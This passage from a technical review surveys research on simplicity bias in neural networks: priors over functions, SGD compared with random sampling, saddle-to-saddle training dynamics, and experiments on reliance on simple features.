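In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit, the error rose steadily for a learner that picked uniformly among the functions that fit 100 training inputs. For the network with $\sigma_w = 1$, the error hardly changed once the limit passed the target's complexity. In 10,000 samples, the network with $\sigma_w = 8$ produced no solution with a complexity below about 70. The network with $\sigma_w = 1$ produced none above about 70, so its stronger bias toward simplicity had much the same effect as an explicit cap on complexity.

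The researchers found a similar pattern in fully connected networks trained on 1,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or 5,000 from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with the number of layers. The advantage of the more strongly biased MNIST networks shrank when the researchers corrupted 25% and then 50% of the labels, which made the target more complex. This evidence is weaker, because $\sigma_w$ also affects how training proceeds, and the prior's predictions cannot be fully calculated for networks this large.

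### Does the result depend on the measure of complexity?

Lempel-Ziv complexity is a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. It depends on the order in which we list a function's inputs, although that order is not part of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues listed the inputs in numerical order and argued that, for simple orderings like this, the effect of the ordering is negligible.

Probability also fell with complexity on other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression found for the function and how often the output changes when one input bit flips. The measures differed in which regularities they detected.

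The bias toward simple functions might be little more than a bias toward nearly constant ones. A function that gives almost every input the same label scores as simple on most measures, and random networks produce many such functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this using only targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones. The networks still made more errors on the more complex targets, so the balance of labels cannot be the whole explanation. They also did better than chance on some targets with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv score, which suggests that the bias depends on regularities that Lempel-Ziv does not detect.

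These checks make it unlikely that the result is an artefact of one compressor, but they do not show which measure describes the bias best. Even true Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language.

### From the prior to the trained network

Bayes' rule connects the prior to a training set $S$:

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

If we accept only functions that fit every training label, $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 for those functions and 0 for the rest, so the data don't change the relative probabilities of the functions that remain. Suppose all 64 training labels are 0. The constant function fits them, and an irregular function also fits them if its ones all fall on the other 64 inputs. If their scores are again 7 and 84 and $\alpha = 1$, the constant function is $2^{77}$ times as probable as the irregular one, both before and after training.

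A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits a random training set of size $m$ with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For $m = 64$, this is $2^{-64}$ if the function is wrong on half the inputs, but about 0.6 if it is wrong on one input in 128. The data therefore quickly rule out very inaccurate functions, while the choice among nearly correct ones depends mostly on the prior.

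Mingard and colleagues multiplied this survival probability by the measured $P(K)$ to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. They approximated the survival probability at each level of complexity from the five most accurate functions they had found at that level. The predictions matched the main trends for both values of $\sigma_w$, for three targets and for several sizes of training set. This is the best evidence that the prior explains the difference between the two networks, since the prediction uses nothing from the training runs.

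The term $P(S)$, the probability that random parameters fit the whole training set, also limits the error. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a result from learning theory which applies to a learner that samples from $P(f \mid S)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected error $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

If a network had no preference among two-class labellings, $P(S)$ would be $2^{-m}$, and for large $m$ the formula would guarantee only that the error is below about 50%, the same as guessing. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, the guaranteed upper bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%, so the guarantee was barely better than guessing.

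### Does training follow the prior?

The calculations above treat training as if it drew parameters at random until some set fit the data. Networks aren't trained this way in practice, so the account also needs evidence that SGD finds functions with probabilities similar to those under random sampling.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD training with random sampling. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images, repeated this a million times, and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images, which have $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible labellings. They estimated the result of random sampling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches an infinitely wide network with random weights.

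The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. A set of 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. Two methods that each make fewer than two mistakes per 100 images will often make the same ones, so some overlap is expected. But the two methods also typically agreed to within a factor of ten on the probability of each common labelling. Similar correlations appeared with other optimisers, architectures and data sets. The researchers concluded that the prior is the main influence on which function training finds, and that settings such as batch size and learning rate have smaller effects.

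Valle Pérez and colleagues had already found that the variance of the weights after SGD training was about a tenth of what they had assumed. When they used the measured variance, their error guarantees rose above 50%. They suggested that SGD might have a stronger or better bias than random sampling. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko also object that the agreement found in 2020 relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that real networks do not satisfy.

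In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) avoided the infinite-width approximation by drawing weights at random until a network fitted the training set, a method called Guess and Check. The resulting networks generalised worse than those trained by SGD. They note that random networks can be biased towards constant predictions, and so do worse than a random function when there are few training examples. Their training sets had at most 32 examples because the number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the size of the training set.

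Pakman and colleagues used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to study larger training sets. The algorithm takes a random walk through weight settings, favoring combinations of training and test accuracy it has rarely visited. It uses the walk to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination, and hence the accuracy that random sampling would most likely reach. Some runs took up to three weeks.

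For their basic network on MNIST, the comparison with gradient descent on the full training set was as follows:

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap did not shrink steadily in every network. In a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. With 600 images, random sampling reached 66% to 77% accuracy across all the networks and both data sets, far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Gradient descent still did better in every case, by 5 to 14 points. So the prior accounts for much of the generalisation in these networks, and training adds more.

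The answer may also depend on the network's depth and width. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices. They proved that Guess and Check generalises better as the network gets deeper but worse as it gets wider. By contrast, Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks did better under random sampling, while depth had mixed effects.

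### Does "large volume" explain generalisation?

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume in parameter space than those that generalise badly. SGD is therefore more likely to reach one that generalises well. This seems to be a rival explanation to simplicity bias, since it is stated only in terms of volume.

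Some versions of the hypothesis concern flat minima, solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training error. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that a minimum twice as flat in each of $N$ directions has $2^N$ times the volume, or about $10^{30}$ times with only 100 parameters.

To test this idea, researchers have trained "poisoned" networks, which fit the training data but generalise badly because of deliberately wrong labels. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume around individual trained networks and found that it was smaller for poisoned ones. They describe this as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis but not enough to confirm or refute any specific version. The volume around one solution may be a poor guide to $P(f)$, because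 $P(f)$ counts all the regions that compute $f$ and, as Fan and colleagues also note, many small regions can add up to a large volume.

Pakman and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that volume is a consequence of simplicity bias and, as a fundamental explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined". When weights are sampled at random, the probability of finding a function is by definition the volume of the weight settings that compute it, weighted by their initial distribution. Saying that random sampling usually generalises because the solutions that generalise have a large volume is therefore a tautology.

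Whether a solution generalises also depends on labels outside the training set. If we reversed those labels, the same weight settings would occupy the same volume but would generalise badly. Simplicity bias doesn't depend on these labels, because we can measure $P(f)$ before choosing any. To explain generalisation, we add a separate claim about the world, that the true labelling is fairly simple.

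This objection is convincing about random sampling, but the volume hypothesis still makes the falsifiable claim that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Peleg and Hein's results count against that claim for small training sets, while Pakman and colleagues' results suggest that it becomes more accurate as the training set grows.

### Weight norm and Kolmogorov complexity

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so favours networks with a small weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that, for one class of networks, the smallest norm that can compute a function depends on the function's Kolmogorov complexity:

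$$\min_{F_\theta = f} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)} \quad \text{as } K(f) \to \infty.$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the function computed by a network with weights $\theta$, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power $p \ge 1$. For $p = 2$ this is the sum of squares that standard weight decay penalises. The weights can take only values spaced $\delta$ apart, up to a fixed maximum. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

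One direction of the proof shows that a network with a small norm has a short description. Every non-zero weight adds at least $\delta^p$ to the norm, so such a network has few non-zero weights, and a program can reproduce it by listing them. For $n$ weights, each value takes only a few bits and each position takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the whole list takes about $n \log_2 n$ bits.

In the other direction, Musat shows how to store any program in the positions of the non-zero weights in a large matrix of mostly zeros, and how to build a network that reads and runs it. If the limiting formula were exact, a function with a complexity of $2^{20}$ (about a million) bits would need a network with roughly 52,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

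The theorem applies to looped transformers, which run the same block repeatedly on a growing context and can carry out any computation, but not to ordinary networks of fixed depth. It describes the smallest possible norm in the limit of very complex functions, and does not show that training would find a network with that norm. Musat adds that, with the right strength of weight decay, the best solution compresses the data about as well as the most probable function under a prior proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$. But the right strength depends on the complexity of the task, which we usually don't know in advance.

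The theorem concerns the smallest norm of any weights that compute $f$, while $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute it, so the theorem does not prove the bound on $P(f)$. Musat tried to extend the result to random weights and found an obstacle. Suppose we draw all the weights independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network produces no output. Musat leaves open whether the weights in the first case could still give a sensible prior over programs.

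## Simplicity as the order in which functions are learned

The second definition of simplicity bias concerns the order in which a network learns functions during training. Training produces a sequence of functions $f_0, f_1, \ldots, f_T$, where $f_t$ is the function the network computes after $t$ steps, starting from random initialization at $f_0$ and ending with the final network at $f_T$. A learner has this kind of simplicity bias if the functions early in the sequence are simpler, by some stated measure, than the later ones.

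The definition puts no limit on how complex the final function can be. A network that ends up memorising random labels can still have the bias if it learned simpler functions first. The Waterbirds network, for example, behaved much like a background rule early in training but not at the end.

### Early experiments

Arpit and colleagues tracked complexity during training by checking how close the decision boundary was to the data. For each validation image, they searched for a tiny change, at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, that would alter the predicted label. The critical sample ratio is the share of images for which they found one. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio rose gradually and then levelled off. It was higher when they replaced the images or the labels with noise.

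They then corrupted the labels of 20% to 80% of the training examples. Validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels, while the critical sample ratio rose sharply. The early peak is better evidence than the ratio that the network learns shared patterns before exceptions, because the ratio measures complexity only indirectly. A simple boundary that passed close to many images would also produce a high ratio.

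Nakkiran and colleagues asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. Let $F$ be the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's prediction and $Y$ the true label. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the number of bits that $F$ reveals about $Y$, and $I(F;Y \mid L)$ is what $F$ still reveals to someone who already knows $L$. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is the difference:

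$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L).$$

They calculated this at the point where the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with a classifier that was equally accurate but made its errors at random. The last two columns give the explained part as a share of $I(F;Y)$.

| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Explained by linear classifier | Explained by random-error classifier |
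|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic data with a wavy boundary | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The third task has the largest contrast but is the least convincing. A classifier with 58% accuracy gives only about 0.02 bits of information per image, and because many linear classifiers do equally well on this task, the researchers trained theirs to imitate the network. The other three tasks don't have this problem. All four results show only that some linear classifier largely agreed with the network on the data, not that the network's boundary was straight.

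Nakkiran and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network on the third task and compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The shallower networks explained 68%, 72% and 72% of its performance at the corresponding points in training, while random-error classifiers explained 20%, 31% and 40%. The phases were less distinct than in the linear case, perhaps because the number of layers is a poor measure of simplicity.

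A third group measured simplicity by frequency, which is how rapidly a function oscillates as its input changes. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1, so that fitting the highest frequencies first would have reduced the error more.

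Rahaman and colleagues called this tendency spectral bias. They also found that small random changes to the trained weights damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones, which suggests that functions with high frequencies occupy a small volume of parameter space. That would connect the order of learning to the prior.

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that shallow, very wide networks learn a frequency $k$ in time proportional to $k^2$, so a frequency of 50 takes 100 times as long as a frequency of 5. However, without constant offset terms in their units, these networks cannot represent certain low-frequency functions, so low frequency does not guarantee that a function will be learned.

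Spectral bias also appears in larger networks and practical problems. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found it in modern image classifiers. Changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the learned function's frequency overall but lower it near the examples of each class, so a smoother function is better only near those examples. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) treats the bias as an obstacle, because networks that solve differential equations perform poorly when the solution contains a wide range of frequencies.

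### Why a linear network learns the strongest pattern first

The clearest explanation of why networks learn some functions before others comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). It studies a network with two layers of weights and no activation function, $y = W_2W_1x$. The network can compute only linear functions, but its training dynamics are nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

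The correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data form a matrix, $\sum yx^\top$. Its singular value decomposition splits it into modes. Each mode links one input pattern to one output pattern, with a strength $s$. Saxe and colleagues assume that the input directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer. Under these assumptions, the modes develop independently.

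For one mode, let $a$ be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and $b$ the weight from the hidden layer to the output pattern. The network's own strength for the mode is $u = ab$, which training moves towards $s$. With small steps, gradient descent follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. If the weights start small, $a = b$ is a reasonable approximation. The product rule then gives

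$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u) = 2u(s-u).$$

Growth is slow at first because $u$ is small, and slow at the end because $s-u$ is small. In between it is fast, so $u$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

Setting $u = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, which changes slowly, the learning time is proportional to $1/s$.

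Suppose the data contain two modes, with strengths 4 and 1, and that $\tau = 1$ and $u_0 = 0.001$. The network reaches half strength on the first mode at $t = 1.04$ and on the second at $t = 3.45$. The second time is 3.3 times the first, and this ratio approaches 4 as the initial weights shrink. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned.

| Time | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 1 |
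|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 2 | >99.9% | 5% |
| 3 | >99.9% | 29% |
| 4 | >99.9% | 75% |
| 6 | >99.9% | 99% |

At $t = 2$, the network computes a roughly rank-one function, which uses a single mode. The squared error, the sum of $(s-u)^2$ over the modes, has fallen from about 17 to 0.9. It then falls slowly until the second mode starts to grow quickly. By $t = 6$ the network has learned both modes almost completely, and the order in which it learned them can't be determined from the final function.

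The two modes are equally simple, since each has rank one. The network learns the stronger mode first, and its function grows more complex only because modes accumulate. If we swapped the two strengths, the network would learn the modes in the opposite order.

The stronger feature can therefore be the more complex one. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026), a convolutional network could classify images by a handwritten digit or by the position of one bright pixel. Checking the pixel seems the simpler rule, but when trained with SGD, the network relied on the digit first and on the pixel only later. With the optimiser Muon, it used both from an earlier stage.

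Saxe and colleagues found that their formula was a good approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights, and even for a tanh network on the same task. They warned that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

### Plateaus in nonlinear networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the account to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and attention, the transformer component that combines information from different positions in the input. The paper measures a function's complexity by the number of units an architecture needs to express it. A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter) or an attention head, depending on the architecture. For linear networks this measure amounts to rank, and for ReLU networks to the number of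 kinks in the function.

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the error still falls in some directions. Training slows down near a saddle point, so the error plateaus. "Saddle-to-saddle dynamics" means that training passes close to a series of saddle points, and the error drops rapidly between them.

The explanation has three parts. First, a wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones. Suppose we take the best network with one hidden neuron, add a copy of that neuron and divide the outgoing weight between the two. The output is unchanged and the gradient is still zero. This point is typically a saddle, since giving the two neurons different weights could reduce the error further.

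Second, a network that behaves like a narrower one can keep doing so during training. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and act as one unit.

Third, part of the network has to grow much faster than the rest, so that the network gains only one or a few effective units each time it leaves a saddle. In linear networks, this happens because some modes are stronger than others, as in the example above. In networks whose output depends on the square of a unit's incoming weights, including a simplified form of attention, small differences in the starting weights are enough. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation $dv/dt = v^2$, whose solution is $v(t) = 1/(1/v_0 - t)$. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, then at $t = 99$ the first has reached 1 while the second is still at 0.038.

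The two causes lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Making all the modes equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks, because the networks learned every mode at once, but only shortened them in the simplified attention model. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the attention model but had little effect in linear networks.

The staged pattern generally does not appear when the initial weights are large and random, because the network does not start close to behaving like a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues also expect it to fail in tanh networks, where the weights become approximately rank one early on but nothing keeps the network near a one-unit solution. Their general results about saddles apply to deep networks, but their analysis of the training path covers only two-layer ones.

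Two papers from 2026 analyse how deeper networks leave the first saddle, where all the weights are near zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer $\ell$ exceeds the others by a factor of at least $\ell^{1/4}$. In the sixteenth layer that factor is at least two, so the layer is biased towards rank one but is not exactly rank one.

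*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long networks with smooth activation functions take to escape the saddle. If the first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the others start at ordinary size, the time grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r = 2$ and as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r \ge 3$. With four such layers, making their initial weights ten times smaller makes the first plateau 100 times longer. The paper also finds that a network with a single output learns several features of the target together, in fixed proportions, as it leaves the saddle. The first rise in performance therefore need not correspond to one feature.

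According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), it is an open problem whether deep networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training. Complexity may not rise throughout training either. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied data in which the label depends on whether two features agree, so no straight boundary separates the classes. They showed, under an assumption they checked by experiment, that the bias towards a few simple features grows stronger late in training.

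### Does the network still rely on what it learned first?

Inferring that a network relies most on what it learned first requires assuming that later training adds to the early function without displacing it. This assumption holds in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues because the modes do not interact, so the mode of strength 4 reaches 4 and stays there. It could also hold if the early function left so little error that later training barely changed it.

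Nakkiran and colleagues cited as evidence that SGD retains the early linear classifier the finding that $I(L;Y \mid F)$ stayed near zero to the end of training, meaning that the linear classifier's prediction added almost no information about the label beyond the network's own. This shows that the network still succeeded where the linear classifier had, but not that it used the same features. A network that labelled every image correctly would pass the test whatever features it used. To find out which features a network relies on, researchers have to test it on inputs where the early and later rules disagree.

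Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They built on *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022), which found that image classifiers first use the mean and covariance of the pixels (their average values and how pairs vary together) and only later use more complicated statistics.

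Belrose and colleagues edited images of one class so that the distribution of values at each pixel matched that of another class. Between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks tended to assign the edited images to the other class, most often around step 512, and they did so less later in training. The researchers also generated artificial images that matched each class only in simple statistics such as the mean and covariance. The networks became good at classifying these images and then lost the ability, even though they were still improving on real ones. They may still have used the simple statistics to some extent, but those statistics no longer determined the classification.

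*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case of replacement. The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences of up to 16 points $(x, y)$, where $y$ was a noisy linear function of $x$, to predict each $y$ from the points before it. The function's coefficients came from a fixed set of $M$ possibilities, which they called tasks.

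One way to solve this is ridge regression, which fits a linear function to the points so far, with a penalty on large coefficients. It works for any task. The other way is to memorise the $M$ tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the points so far. This is more accurate than ridge regression on the training tasks but less accurate on new ones.

For intermediate values of $M$, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then shifted to relying on the memorised tasks. Its error on new tasks fell and then rose. The early function was simpler and generalised to new tasks, so judging the final network by what it learned first would overestimate its performance on them.

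Carroll and colleagues explain the switch by a trade-off between error and complexity that shifts during training. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, a learner with $n$ examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy matters more as $n$ increases. If the simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher and a complexity 10 lower, for example, the learner prefers it until $n$ is about 9,100. Their estimates of the transformer's complexity supported this account. Still, SGD is not Bayesian inference, and treating a longer training run as a larger $n$ is an analogy.

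The early strategy can also help build the one that replaces it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers that first learned to label an item from examples in the input. After long training, they switched to combining those examples with associations stored in their weights. The first strategy appeared partly because it lay close to the path to the second.

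The order can also be reversed. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), some models moved from using examples in the input to using stored associations, but models predicting sine waves began with stored associations and used the examples only later.

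## Experiments that put simple and complex features in the same input

Under the third definition, simplicity bias is a trained network's tendency to rely on the simplest feature, by some stated measure, when several features predict the label. To test for this, researchers need to know what the features are, how simple each one is and how well each predicts the label. Natural photographs don't come with this information, so most of the experiments use constructed inputs.

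### Measuring simplicity and reliance

Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If the feature is a single number, each piece is a threshold. In their linear feature, one class lies between $-1$ and $-0.1$ and the other between $0.1$ and $1$, so one threshold at zero separates them. In a $k$-slab feature, the two classes alternate in $k$ bands, so a classifier needs $k-1$ thresholds. A 5-slab feature needs 4 thresholds and a 7-slab feature needs 6.

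Their synthetic inputs normally have 50 such features. One data set has a single linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and another has a single 5-slab feature and 49 7-slab features. Every feature in these two data sets predicts the label perfectly and covers the same range, with the same gap of 0.2 between neighbouring bands, so the linear feature does not benefit from a wider gap. The researchers also rotated the data at random so that no single input to the network corresponds to one feature.

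Shah and colleagues also built an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with an automobile, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. There are 50,000 training images. The digit is analogous to the linear feature and the photograph to the slabs, though they did not count linear pieces for either half.

To find out which features a trained network $f$ relies on, they randomised some features and left the rest alone. Let $S$ be the simple feature and $S^c$ all the others. The $S$-randomised accuracy is

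$$A_S = \Pr\left[f(\tilde{x}_S, x_{S^c}) = y\right],$$

where $\tilde{x}_S$ is the value of the simple feature in a different, randomly chosen example. The simple feature still looks normal but no longer has any connection with the label $y$. If $A_S$ falls to 50% with two equally common classes, the network cannot classify without the simple feature. If randomising everything else leaves the accuracy unchanged, the network does not need the complex features.

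Accuracy alone could miss a weak influence, because the complex features might raise a network's confidence without ever changing its answer. Shah and colleagues therefore also measured how well the scores from which the network derives its labels separate the classes. They used the AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for chance.

### Exclusive reliance on the simplest feature

On both synthetic data sets, randomising the one simple feature reduced the AUC to about 0.5, while randomising all 49 complex features left the AUC at 1.0 and the distribution of scores essentially unchanged. This happened in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units gave the same result with one linear feature and 249 complex ones.

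The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs.

The results on MNIST-CIFAR were similar. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, classified the images almost perfectly by the digit, and replacing the photographs at random did not change their accuracy. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

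Shah and colleagues found the same outcome after varying many parts of the network and its training. On the synthetic data, they tried three optimisers, four activation functions, dropout (which switches off random units during training), weight decay, and initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. They also repeated the image experiment with other digits and photographs. However, Teney and colleagues later shifted reliance towards the photograph by searching for a new activation function.

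Networks that started from ordinary random weights all came to rely on the simple feature, but starting from weights that already encoded the complex solution changed the result. Shah and colleagues trained a network on 7-slab features alone, then substituted a linear feature for one slab feature that the network did not use and continued training. The network came to rely on the linear feature but still relied partly on the slab features. If they first mixed in at least an equal share of random weights, it ended up relying on the linear feature alone.

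Relying on one feature also makes a network easier to fool. A classifier that combined all the features would have a larger margin, so an input would have to change more before the predicted label changed. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small perturbation that would make a network misclassify many MNIST-CIFAR images, and 99.3% of the perturbation they found was in the half of the image containing the digit.

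### Why a small network learns the linear feature

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simplified data set. Each input has $d$ coordinates. The first equals the label, $-1$ or $+1$. The second is a 3-slab feature that equals 0 in the negative class and $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability in the positive class. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are random noise.

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Training adjusts only the weights into the hidden layer, which start small and random. Given at least on the order of $d^2$ examples, the network classifies new inputs almost perfectly after a number of steps that does not grow with $d$. At that point, each hidden unit's weight on the linear coordinate is larger than its weight on the slab coordinate by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 coordinates, this factor is roughly 100,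 ignoring constants and logarithms. The slab weights have barely moved from their initial values.

This may be because the linear coordinate averages $-1$ in one class and $+1$ in the other, so the examples push a hidden unit's weight on it in a consistent direction. The slab coordinate averages zero in both classes, so early in training the updates from different examples mostly cancel. The network can therefore solve the task before it learns anything from the slab coordinate.

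The theorem covers a short period of training on a very regular data set, so it cannot explain why the larger networks behaved the same way. But it shows that the preference for simple features can arise without a penalty on complexity, even when the network is large enough to use both features.

### When the simple feature is less accurate

In these experiments, the simple feature was as accurate as the complex ones, so a network could ignore the complex features without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature less accurate. For 10% of the examples, they drew its value from between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ regardless of the class. A classifier can only guess the class from such a value, so it can reach at most $90\% + 5\% = 95\%$ accuracy using the linear feature alone. The other 49 features were 7-slabs, and each still predicted the label perfectly.

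The researchers trained six fully connected networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, on 40,000 examples. For each network they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Training could run for up to 10 million updates.

Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, but it fell to about 50% when Shah and colleagues randomised the linear feature. They found no reliance on the slabs. Networks of the same kinds reached about 100% on the same amount of data without the linear feature, so adding this less accurate feature lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

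The harm here is that learning one strategy prevents or delays learning another that would add accuracy. This is not a shortcut failure in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because the training and test examples came from the same distribution and the linear feature was right 95% of the time in both.

The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above 95%, so they must have fitted many of the ambiguous examples without learning the rule that explains them. About 4,000 training examples had an uninformative linear value, and storing their labels separately takes about 4,000 bits. A single 7-slab rule fits every example and, even after the rotation, takes only about 900 bits to specify (50 numbers for its direction and six for its thresholds, at 16 bits each).

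A learner that looked for the shortest description of the whole training set would therefore choose a slab. The networks preferred the simpler feature but ended up with a function that is more complicated by this count. A preference for simple functions among those that fit the data cannot explain this. It is more plausible that the networks learned the simple feature first and that something then kept them from learning the slabs, possibly because the gradients vanish once the simple feature classifies most examples correctly.

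In another experiment, Shah and colleagues found that combining several networks did not improve accuracy when the data included a linear feature. They raised the share of uninformative linear values to 50%, which limits the linear feature to 75% accuracy, and used a smaller training set. Groups of three, five and ten independently trained networks all stayed at 75%, because the networks relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes. When all the features were 5-slabs, different networks learned different features, and combining ten networks raised accuracy by about 20 points.

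This is the strongest evidence that simplicity bias can do harm without a change in conditions, but it comes from one family of small networks and one kind of artificial data. Shah and colleagues note that other training settings might avoid the problem. More data might also help, since Marty and colleagues predict that learners move from simple to complex features as the training set grows.

### Proofs for broader kinds of data

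The theorem by Morwani and colleagues covers a much wider class of data. According to the theorem, a very wide network relies only on the feature with a straight boundary if it starts in the "rich" regime, where the weights change substantially during training, and if training converges.

The proof relies on an earlier result that such networks converge to a classifier with the largest possible margin. Shah and colleagues found that networks give up margin by using one feature, but they define margin differently. They measure how far an input must move to change its predicted label, while Morwani and colleagues measure the size of the network's output on its least certain example, with the total size of the weights held fixed. A network can have the largest possible margin under the second definition and still misclassify an input after a small change to it.

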